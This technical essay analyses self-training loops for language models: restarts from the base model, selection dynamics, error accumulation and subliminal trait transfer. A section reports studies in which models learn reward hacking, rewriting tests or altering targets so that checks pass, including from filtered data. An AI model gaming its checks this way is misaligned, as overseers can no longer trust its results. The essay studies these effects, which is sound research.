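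Under the second idealisation, a restart with a binary filter makes no progress after the first round. Suppose the base model solves a problem 25% of the time and $\alpha = 0.5$. After one round the success rate is $0.5 \times 25\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 62.5\%$. The first round doesn't change the relative proportions of the correct answers, so once the filter removes the wrong ones, the second round's training data has the same distribution as the first's. Restarting from the base model therefore produces the same policy again. Continuing from the current policy would raise the success rate to about 81% and 91% in the next two rounds.

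ReST-EM did not stall like this on its training problems. Newly solved problems and transfer between problems may account for the later gains. Alternatively, training may move log-probabilities, as in the first idealisation, but towards a target that leaves wrong answers a little probability. If each wrong answer gets 1% of the weight of a correct one, restarting at $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the success rate from 25% to 77%, 91% and 95% over three rounds, with a limit of about 97%.

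### Theorems on the same recursion

Population geneticists have studied the second idealisation since 1978, when John Kingman proposed it as a model of selection and mutation. *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (Dereich and Mörters, 2012) describes a population whose members each have a fitness between 0 and 1. In each generation, some members descend from the existing population in proportion to fitness. The rest are mutants, whose fitness is drawn from a fixed distribution regardless of ancestry. If fitness is the filter weight and the mutants are the base model's answers, this is a restart with a mutation rate of $1-\alpha$.

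Kingman proved that the population settles into a limit that does not depend on where it began. Which of two kinds of limit it reaches depends on the quantity

$$(1-\alpha)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[\frac{1}{1-f(y)}\right].$$

If this quantity is at least 1, the limit is a skewed version of the mutant distribution. If it is less than 1, a positive share of the population gathers at the maximum fitness, even if mutants almost never land there. Dereich and Mörters call this condensation.

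The anchor can be weak at the top of the scale. Suppose the base model's scores thin out steadily towards the maximum, so that 1% of its answers score above 0.9 and only 0.01% above 0.99. The expectation is then 2, and condensation begins once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.8$, 60% of the policy's probability ends up at the maximum score, and the other 40% spreads evenly over the range below. This takes many rounds. Dereich and Mörters prove that after $n$ generations the gathering group is still at a distance of order $1/n$ from the maximum, so a loop of three rounds would show only the beginning. The loop can still settle if the fitted fraction varies. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020) proves convergence when the mutation rate changes at random from one generation to the next.

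The loop of Ferbach and colleagues, in which people pick favourites among $K$ samples, follows the same recursion when a share $1-\alpha$ of the training data comes from the initial model. They show that the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, stays above its initial level by at least

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\; \frac{K-1}{K}\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward. They also bound the divergence from the initial model, but only when $\alpha K < 1$:

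$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0) \leq \log \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha K}.$$

Choosing the best of $K$ samples can multiply an answer's probability by at most $K$, so $\alpha K < 1$ is the spread condition in its worst case. With $K = 4$, the guarantee holds only when the curated share $\alpha$ is below 1/4. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it limits the divergence to $\log 4$, about 1.39. A training run that gets most of the way to its target is far outside the range of $\alpha$ that the guarantee covers.

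In an experiment with small images, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images that a classifier labelled with confidence. When the model trained only on curated samples, the ten image classes became increasingly unequal in size. With one third curated samples and two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose before levelling off.

Ferbach and colleagues build the factor $1-\alpha$ into the mixture of training data, so training for longer only reproduces that mixture more faithfully. When each round restarts from the base model, the factor comes from unfinished training instead, so every extra step reduces it.

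Research on unfiltered retraining shows more clearly that real data can act as an anchor without a restart. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) retrained image generators on real images mixed with the models' own output, resuming each round from the previous round's weights. They prove that such a loop stays close to the best achievable model if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Their proof requires generated images to make up less than a third of the mixture. Ferbach and colleagues later extended it to larger shares of generated images, for models that can match the real data closely enough.

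In experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on small photographs remained stable as long as generated images did not outnumber real ones. A model of human faces was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. All models trained only on their own output deteriorated. These results concern closeness to real data rather than to a base model, and the training included no reward that would move the models away from that data.

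An anchor of either kind limits the size of a change but does not correct its direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds malicious users to the setting of Ferbach and colleagues. If these users' choices conflict with what ordinary users want, mixing in real data no longer guarantees that the average reward stays above its starting level. After many rounds, the loss allowed by the paper's lower bound is proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$, so for the same degree of conflict it is five times as large at $\alpha = 0.9$ as at $\alpha = 0.5$. By the same reasoning, a restart can slow the damage from a faulty reward model, but the policy still moves in the wrong direction.

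### Learners who share a prior

Research on how languages evolve supplies another argument for the anchor that does not depend on how a network interpolates. In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from the previous learner's output and then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about which languages are likely before they hear any examples. A restart has this structure because every model begins with the same base weights and learns from its predecessor's samples. In a continuation, each learner would also inherit the previous learner's beliefs.

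Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who use Bayes' rule to combine the examples with the prior, then choose a language at random according to the resulting probabilities. Over many generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke and however many examples each learner hears. The chain of learners alternates between drawing examples given a language and drawing a language given examples. This is Gibbs sampling, and it preserves the joint distribution of languages and examples that the prior implies.

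Suppose two languages have prior probabilities of 80% and 20%, and each learner hears one utterance, which points to the speaker's true language 90% of the time. Learners taught by a speaker of the rarer language switch to the common one in 37% of cases, and learners taught by a speaker of the common language switch to the rarer one in 9%. The switches balance when 20% speak the rarer language, as in the prior. The influence of the first speaker shrinks each generation by a factor of $1 - 0.37 - 0.09$, or about 0.53 using the unrounded rates. This factor corresponds to $\alpha$. More utterances per learner bring it closer to 1, which slows the return to the prior but doesn't change the final 20% share.

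Selection changes the share at which each language settles. If utterances that point to the rarer language are twice as likely to reach the next learner, that language's share rises from 20% to 30% and stays there. The learners' shared prior keeps this preference from compounding indefinitely, just as restarting from the base model does when the fit is incomplete.

Fine-tuning, however, searches for one set of weights that fits well. This is closer to choosing the most probable language than to drawing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish show that chains of learners that choose the most probable language follow a variant of expectation-maximisation, and that the amount of data then affects where they end up. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter that rules out some hypotheses, and proves that a chain of these learners settles on a peak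 of the prior among those that remain. If two good hypotheses are almost equally likely at the start, the slightly less likely one can disappear. A shared prior can therefore amplify the base model's biases instead of restoring its distribution.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used restarts to recreate this structure with two language models of seven billion parameters. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation's model. They restarted to give every learner the same prior and to separate the decline of the data from drift in the weights. One of their measures is how consistently similar meanings go with similar sentence structures. Without a filter, this score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in chains that began with natural text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 in chains that began with artificially regular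 text.

The starting texts had lost most of their influence, as the theory of a shared prior predicts. But the chain that began with natural text was still falling at the tenth generation, and the rarest quarter of sentence constructions retained only 32% of its original diversity. Sampling probably contributed, because Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens, both of which favour common forms in every generation. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, the measure began to fall in the second generation instead of the fourth.

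In these chains, keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and coherence held the measure at 0.48, while keeping a random 70% left it at 0.33. The comparison with Bayesian learners is still loose. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference may cause a chain to gradually lose information about the true distribution of its data.

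### What sets the fitted fraction

None of the loops discussed so far has a setting called $\alpha$. It results from several other choices, and the simplest model in which to trace them is a linear model with a squared loss. Such a loss separates into independent directions in the space of weights. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, which measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ removes a share $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining distance. After $n$ steps a share $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$ is left, so for $0 < \eta\lambda < 1$

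$$\alpha = 1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^n.$$

Each direction has its own fitted fraction and hence its own limit $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Consider 50 steps of training and two directions, with $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.001$:

| | Quickly learned direction | Slowly learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance removed per step | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fitted fraction after 50 steps | 99.5% | 4.9% |
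| Most selection a restart can accumulate, in exact rounds | 193 | 0.05 |

Over a loop of realistic length, the restart does not hold the model back in the first direction, but it keeps the model almost where it began in the second. The restart least limits the changes that the network learns fastest, which are not necessarily the ones a developer wants. An answer format, a tone of voice or a shortcut that earns a high score may be easier to learn than a better method of proof. Large networks are not linear, but they too learn some features of their data much sooner than others.

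Roe and colleagues' experiments with an effusive tone suggest how high the fitted fraction $\alpha$ can be for a stylistic trait. Without a filter, each restart should multiply the trait's strength, measured in log-odds, by $\alpha$. To keep even 80% of its strength over 20 cycles, the trait would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.99, and in some of those runs it lasted that long. This estimate is rough because their strength scale is not log-odds.

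More steps and a higher learning rate both raise $\alpha$. STaR's schedule grows from 40 steps in the first round to 7,912 in the thirtieth, so the restart keeps later models less close to the base model. If the learning rate stayed the same, the fitted fraction in the slowly learned direction above would rise from 4% to 99.96%. By the thirtieth round, almost all of one model's change in that direction would carry over to the next.

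Singh and colleagues use the validation reward to decide when a round ends, so $\alpha$ depends on it too. If moving further from the base model increases the reward on new problems of the same kind, training continues and the fit becomes more complete. This rule can protect against memorising the training problems, but it does not specifically protect performance on held-out tasks, because the validation problems do not measure it.

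A small LoRA adapter can also keep the fit incomplete, even at the optimum, because it can change the weights only in a limited number of directions. In directions it cannot reach, the fitted fraction is zero however long training lasts. Training the same adapter across rounds without restarting has the same limit, so it comes from the adapter rather than the restart.

The number of samples affects both the length of training and the quality of the target. With a fixed number of passes through the data, more samples mean more training steps. In the chains of Guo and colleagues, three passes through 50,000 passages in batches of 32 take about 4,700 steps, while 5,000 passages would take about 470. With 5,000 passages, their measure of sentence structure peaked in the first or second generation instead of the third. A stronger pull from the shared prior could explain the earlier peak, but so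 could greater sampling noise. For Bayesian learners, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a related result that, with $n$ possible languages and training sessions of fixed length, the chain stops learning anything new after on the order of $\log n \log\log n$ rounds.

A developer who anchors training to the base model with a KL penalty or a fixed share of base-model data chooses the anchor's strength and can report it. With a restart, the strength depends on the stopping rule, the learning rate and the data. In the linear example, it differs by a factor of several thousand between two directions in the same run. It also falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so training each round more thoroughly weakens the anchor even if the developer still restarts from the base model every time.

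## Errors stored in the weights and errors carried by the samples

A restart discards the latest weights but keeps the latest samples, so it removes a fitting error only if the samples don't carry it. Suppose a round of training on mathematics makes a model worse at translating French. The loop generates only solutions to mathematics problems, so no French enters the next training set and the damage exists only in the weights. A restart removes the damage, while a continuation starts the next round with it and may add to it.

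Errors in the accepted answers return after a restart because the base model is trained on those answers. For example, a model might learn to simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to give the right result, 1/4. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and the next round teaches the same mistake to the base model. Stylistic habits and loss of variety carry over in the same way. The filter selects against an error only if the error makes answers fail more often.

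### How errors add up

A short calculation shows how much error a restart can remove. Let $e_t$ be the error after round $t$ in one measurable property of the policy, such as the log-odds of a particular kind of answer. Each round adds a new error $\varepsilon_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the earlier ones.

Outside the trained task, the training data contain no information about the property. If each round continues from the previous round's weights, the new error adds to the old one, so $e_t = e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ and the variance grows to $t\sigma^2$ after $t$ rounds. Restarting from the base model leaves only the newest error, so the variance stays at $\sigma^2$.

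On the trained task, the samples reproduce the error of the policy that wrote them. A restart begins without that error and moves towards the samples by the fitted fraction $\alpha$:

$$e_t = \alpha e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_t) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^{2(t-1)}\right) \longrightarrow \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

With an exact fit, $\alpha = 1$ and the sum is $t\sigma^2$. A continuation also reaches $t\sigma^2$ here for any fitted fraction, because its starting weights and its samples contain the same error.

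| Variance of the error, in units of $\sigma^2$ | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, on or off the trained task | 3 | 10 | none |
| Restart, off the trained task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restart, on the trained task, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Restart, on the trained task, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Restart, on the trained task, exact fit | 3 | 10 | none |

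In a loop of three rounds at $\alpha = 0.9$, restarting from the base model removes two thirds of the variance on other tasks but less than a fifth on the trained task. This fits the results Singh and colleagues reported for ReST-EM, which did as well on the trained task as continuing from the previous round's model and transferred better to other tasks.

Real errors are probably not independent. If every round on mathematics data shifts the model's French in the same direction by an amount $b$, ten rounds of continuation produce an error of $10b$, while independent errors would typically reach only about $3.2\sigma$. Restarting from the base model each round keeps the error at $b$. On the trained task, however, the same shift per round builds up to $b/(1-\alpha)$ even with restarts, which is also $10b$ at $\alpha = 0.9$.

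Sampling alone can make $\sigma$ large. Suppose two correct methods for a problem are equally likely, and the training set contains ten solutions to it. The share of solutions that use the first method has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If the model fitted each problem separately and exactly, it would pass all of this error on to the next round. In a real network, the errors partly cancel because many problems share the same methods and weights.

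### Traits that travel in unrelated data

The calculation assumes that damage to a held-out task leaves no trace in the loop's samples. Research on subliminal learning casts doubt on this. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, showed that a language model can pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

In the main design, a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every completion that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. A student that starts from the same base model then trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction. Researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

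The effect can be very strong. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat about 1% of the time before training and 87% of the time after training with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with 10,000 lists and a rank-32 adapter.

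A model can have a trait for a while before it shows in sampled answers. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026) describes a run in which the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to the word was rising from the start.

The same effect occurs outside language models, in a small image classifier. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues using a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits through the first ten outputs. The extra outputs change only because they share the network's inner layers, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes of the same design.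 The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to copy the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it was trained on no images of digits.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's training have changed them by a small amount $\Delta$. On some input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The component of this step along the teacher's change is

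$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher whenever their outputs on that input differ, and it never moves away. This holds even if the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

A restarted loop meets the condition of shared starting weights, because the sampling policy and its successor both start from the base model. If training on mathematics has damaged the sampling policy's ability in French, then under the theorem part of that damage could pass to the successor through the mathematics solutions it trains on. This hardly matters when each round continues from the previous round's weights, because the successor's starting weights already contain the damage.

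However, *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result, which guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of the later steps in a round of training. A larger change in the teacher makes the signal clearer at first, but it can also reduce the fraction of that change that the student can recover. Kitkana and Arora measured the later steps in their classifier and found that the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps, although the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075. When they removed this small component from every update that had it, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

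In the theorem and the classifier, the student also trains on the teacher's exact outputs. ReST-EM trains on sampled text, which contains one token at each position instead of the probabilities of every possible token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that traits passed to the student more reliably and with less training when it learned from full probabilities.

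### The dispute over adapters and shared weights

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was weak at low adapter ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and declined at high ranks. The rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each weight matrix. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. If this result were general, hidden traits would pose little risk to a loop that trains all the model's weights.

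Feng and colleagues trace these results to the learning rate and the amount of data. Low-rank adapters need a higher learning rate under the usual settings, and once they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples brought the student to only 3%, but with 500,000 it transferred the preference strongly. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times did not make up for the lack of new ones. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherent text, so their figures show possible rather than typical transfer.

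Small adapters were not essential in two other works either. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the log-probability of the trait's answers rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, and fully fine-tuned students also showed the trait. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open model, with full fine-tuning and the simplest form of gradient descent.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and the student need a common origin. They compared copies of one pretrained model with models that differed in their random initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. For each pairing they counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much the preference had grown:

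| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights are therefore not strictly necessary, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student can decode the signal only if it has them. They still make a large difference in this setting, and a restarted loop always belongs in the top row. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

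The trait can also be carried by statistics that no filter on individual answers would detect. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training lists with random draws that matched the teacher's lists only in how often each number came first. In the Pythia models, training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer.

Mathematics solutions and code can also carry traits, and they are closer to ReST-EM's data than lists of numbers are. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong trained students on GSM8K solutions and Python completions from teachers that preferred certain animals or colours, after removing open mentions of the trait. Students often gained more on a related trait than on the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald made its student favour green. Across all settings, some other trait gained more than the teacher's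 own in 75% of cases. If side effects of training behave like these preferences, the damage that returns through the samples may differ from the original damage.

Conditions in a self-training loop are in some respects less favourable for transferring hidden traits than those in these experiments. Most teachers in the experiments were given a strong trait on purpose, through an instruction or special training, while a loop's side effects on other tasks are accidental and probably weaker. The experiments also cover a single transfer from teacher to student instead of a series of rounds, and their usual filter checks the format of an answer, not whether it solves a problem. The amount of data also matters. ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions for each of 7,500 mathematics problems, or 75,000 per round. That is between the 25,800 examples at which full fine-tuning hardly transferred the preference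 for cats and the 500,000 at which it transferred the preference strongly, though the thresholds for mathematics solutions may be quite different.

Context also limits how far a hidden trait carries over to held-out tasks. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, the 50.4% figure for wolves was measured with the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that the student had in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Questions on a held-out task usually look different from those in the loop, so a hidden trait may show mainly on the trained task. The questions don't have to match exactly, though, since the one about a favourite animal never appeared in the training data.

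It is unclear whether staying close to the base model reduces the transfer of hidden traits. With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference for cats. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on the size of its changes, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter, or more so. They suggest that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than many small adjustments. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty towards the base model reduced the transfer, both with number lists and with written reasoning. In Kitkana and Arora's classifier, a similar penalty that fades during training lowered digit accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Incomplete training from the base model acts like a penalty on distance from it, so when each round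 restarts there, the same incomplete training that limits visible selection might weaken a hidden trait or strengthen it.

### Reward hacking in accepted answers

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The samples can carry visible hacks, because a filter that the model has fooled accepts the answer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task to measure this, in which a model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes its expression into one file, and a second file contains the tests. It can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem, by changing the problem or by making the tests always succeed. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the expression is actually correct.

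Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, were hacks. They fine-tuned several smaller models on this set for five passes, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests.

After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. But several models that had not hacked during reinforcement learning alone began to do so within 100 steps when they were fine-tuned first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96%, and it also hacked on another coding benchmark. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data first, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78% of problems without hacking. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack, even with the hacks in its data.

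The data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the tests, while a smaller model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach.

This design differs from a ReST-EM loop in two main ways. The answers came from a stronger model instead of the student's own earlier version, and the hacking grew under reinforcement learning, not through further rounds of filtered fine-tuning. If the test is fixed and binary, and each round fits the accepted answers exactly, later rounds would not increase the share of hacks. For example, if the base model solves a problem honestly 25% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, hacks would make up 1 in 26 accepted answers, or 3.8%, in every round. The 96% therefore does not predict the result of such a loop. The experiment does show that a few accepted hacks can leave a tendency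 that a test of the fine-tuned model would miss.

Hard problems make the contamination worse. Khalifa and colleagues observed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, so hacks may be most common where honest answers are rare. ReST-EM's cap on solutions per problem then increases the hacks' share of the training data. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem honestly in 30 of 32 attempts and passes a hard one only by hacking, in 2 of 32. Hacks are 2 of the 32 accepted answers (6%) without a cap, but 2 of 12 (17%) with a cap of ten answers per problem. Khalifa and colleagues also found, in a test with small models and 2,000 training examples, that hacking began sooner when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the data than when they made up 5%.

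Removing every hack from the training examples may not stop a model from learning to hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems where one of the visible tests was wrong, so the model could pass it only by writing a special case. When the system prompt told it to pass the tests even by special-casing, the model special-cased in 28% of its answers. The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, removed the remaining hacks and checked the result by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the system prompt.

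The resulting model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every answer in its training data was honest. It had probably learned to think more about passing the tests on such problems from the reasoning that came before those answers. Half of these reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

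Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, since other OpenAI models also hacked more after training with the system prompt removed than after training on the same data with it left in. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, the hack rate still fell below its starting level. The experiment did not include training on the final code alone, which would show how much the written reasoning contributes.

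The change of prompt is the main difference from ReST-EM, which trains on the prompts it samples from. Hacking decreased when the experimenters kept the system prompt in the training data, which is closer to a ReST-EM round. STaR is closer to the harmful version because it removes its answer hints before training. The model could then learn to reason backwards from an answer even when no answer is known. Restarting from the base model would not prevent this, because the backwards reasoning is in the samples.

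### When passing through samples removes noise

An error in the samples does not always carry over to the next model. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses this in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model fits noisy labels. In each later round, the latest model labels new random inputs, and a new model fits those labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights.

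The model has more weights ($p$) than training examples ($n$), so each dataset determines the weights in only $n$ of $p$ directions. The new model sets the rest to zero. If $P_t$ is the projection onto the directions that round $t$ covers, the weights follow

$$\hat\beta_t = P_t\, \hat\beta_{t-1}.$$

Noise spreads over all directions, so each round removes a share of it. A strong signal lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, and nearly every dataset covers it well. If the inputs vary $s$ times as much along the signal's direction as along the others, and $\tau = p/n - 1$, then each round divides the variance of pure noise by $1+\tau$ and multiplies the signal by $s/(s+\tau)$.

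With twice as many weights as examples and $s = 25$, noise loses half its variance per round while the signal keeps 96% of its size. The following table applies Wu and colleagues' formulas to this case, with a signal of size 1 and a noise variance of 4 in the first labels:

| Round | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noisy labels) | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
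| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |

The total falls until the third round, then rises because the loss of signal outweighs the removal of noise. Wu and colleagues call these effects signal forgetting and denoising.

Both effects depend on the restart. Gradient descent from zero weights leads to the smallest weights that fit the data, so every round in this analysis starts from the same initial model. Continuing from $\hat\beta_{t-1}$ would leave the weights unchanged, because they already fit their own labels perfectly. All the signal and all the noise would remain.

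New inputs are just as important. If every round used the same inputs, $P_t$ would be the same projection each time, and the refitted model would be identical to the last one. ReST-EM reuses the same problems in every round, so this kind of denoising could help little on those problems, however often it restarts. A loop that used new problems each round would benefit more.

Wu and colleagues' model has no filter, and its only noise is in the first set of labels. Self-training a language model adds fresh sampling noise in every round, so errors settle at a level where each round removes as much error as it adds, as in the limit $\sigma^2/(1-\alpha^2)$. Each round also starts from a pretrained model instead of zero weights. In directions that the samples cover poorly, changes from earlier rounds therefore fade, whether they were errors or real improvements, and the base model's behaviour takes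 their place.

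## Rebuilding from the base model on a growing dataset

STaR and ReST-EM discard the old training data along with the old weights. A loop can instead keep every answer it has accepted and retrain the base model on the whole collection. In this cumulative restart, the dataset is all that carries over from one round to the next. In a fresh restart, which trains only on the newest samples, earlier rounds affect the new model only through behavior that the latest policy still reproduces.

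### Accumulation slows selection but does not bound it

Suppose that every round adds the same number of accepted answers and that the fit is exact. The policy is then the average of all the filtered distributions so far:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1} \sum_{i=1}^{t+1} q_i = \frac{t}{t+1}\, p_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\, q_{t+1}.$$

The right-hand side is $p_t$ moved a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards the newest filtered distribution. Although each round restarts from the base model's weights, the policy changes as if each round continued from the previous one with a smaller step.

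For a rare behaviour with probability $a_t$ and relative filter weight $w$, this gives

$$a_{t+1} \approx \frac{t+w}{t+1}\, a_t.$$

For behaviour A, $w = 2$ and the successive factors are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on. Their product after $t$ rounds is $t+1$, while a fresh restart multiplies the probability by $2^t$. Without the approximation for rare behaviours, the two designs compare as follows:

| Exact rounds | A, fresh samples only | A, all samples so far |
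|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 24% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 56% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 9.5% |

A passes 50% in the seventh round with fresh samples, but takes about 180 rounds with accumulated samples. It still passes 50% eventually because the sum $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ grows without limit.

For other filter weights, growth falls from $w^t$ to roughly $t^{w-1}$. This reduction is large when the filter slightly prefers a behaviour, but less reassuring when an answer exploits the scoring. With $w = 10$, five rounds multiply the frequency of a very rare behaviour by 100,000 if each round trains only on fresh samples, and by about 2,000 if the samples accumulate.

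Incomplete training does not change these results much. In the version that averages probabilities, accumulating data changes how long a behaviour takes to settle, but not the level at which it settles or the condition for it to spread, $\alpha w > 1$.

### Coverage and sampling noise

With a fixed binary filter and an exact fit, every filtered distribution is the same, so averaging them has no effect on selection. Accumulation is still useful because each round draws a finite number of samples. If the policy solves a problem in only 2% of attempts, a fresh restart may have a solution to train on in one round and none in the next. If the loop keeps the solutions it finds, the training set has an 86% chance of containing one after three rounds of 32 attempts, even if the policy has not improved.

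Old samples also dilute new sampling errors. With fresh samples and an exact fit, the variance of the error on the trained task grows to $t\sigma^2$. In a cumulative restart, the error from round $k$ enters with weight $1/k$, so the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t^2}\right) \longrightarrow \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2.$$

After ten rounds, the fitting error is $1.55\sigma^2$ with accumulation and $10\sigma^2$ without it. Accumulation therefore bounds this kind of error, but it does not bound the effect of selection.

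A growing dataset also keeps bad examples. If an early policy exploited a flaw in the filter, its answers remain after later policies have stopped producing anything similar. A developer who finds these answers can delete them and retrain, which is much easier than removing an error stored in weights. But the developer also has to delete answers from later policies that learned the same exploit.

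### Polu and colleagues: retraining on every proof found

Theorem proving suits this design because it is very hard to get an invalid proof past a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used the proof assistant Lean and a language model with 774 million parameters. Their starting point $\theta_0$ was a pretrained model further trained on human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but not yet on any of its own output.

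The model proposes single proof steps, and a search procedure combines them into proofs. Each iteration uses the current model to search once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems. The training set consists of the original human proof steps, all distinct proof steps from successful searches in any iteration so far, and examples that teach the model to estimate how long a proof of a given goal will be. Polu and colleagues fine-tune $\theta_0$ on this set for one epoch (one pass through the data) to produce the next model.

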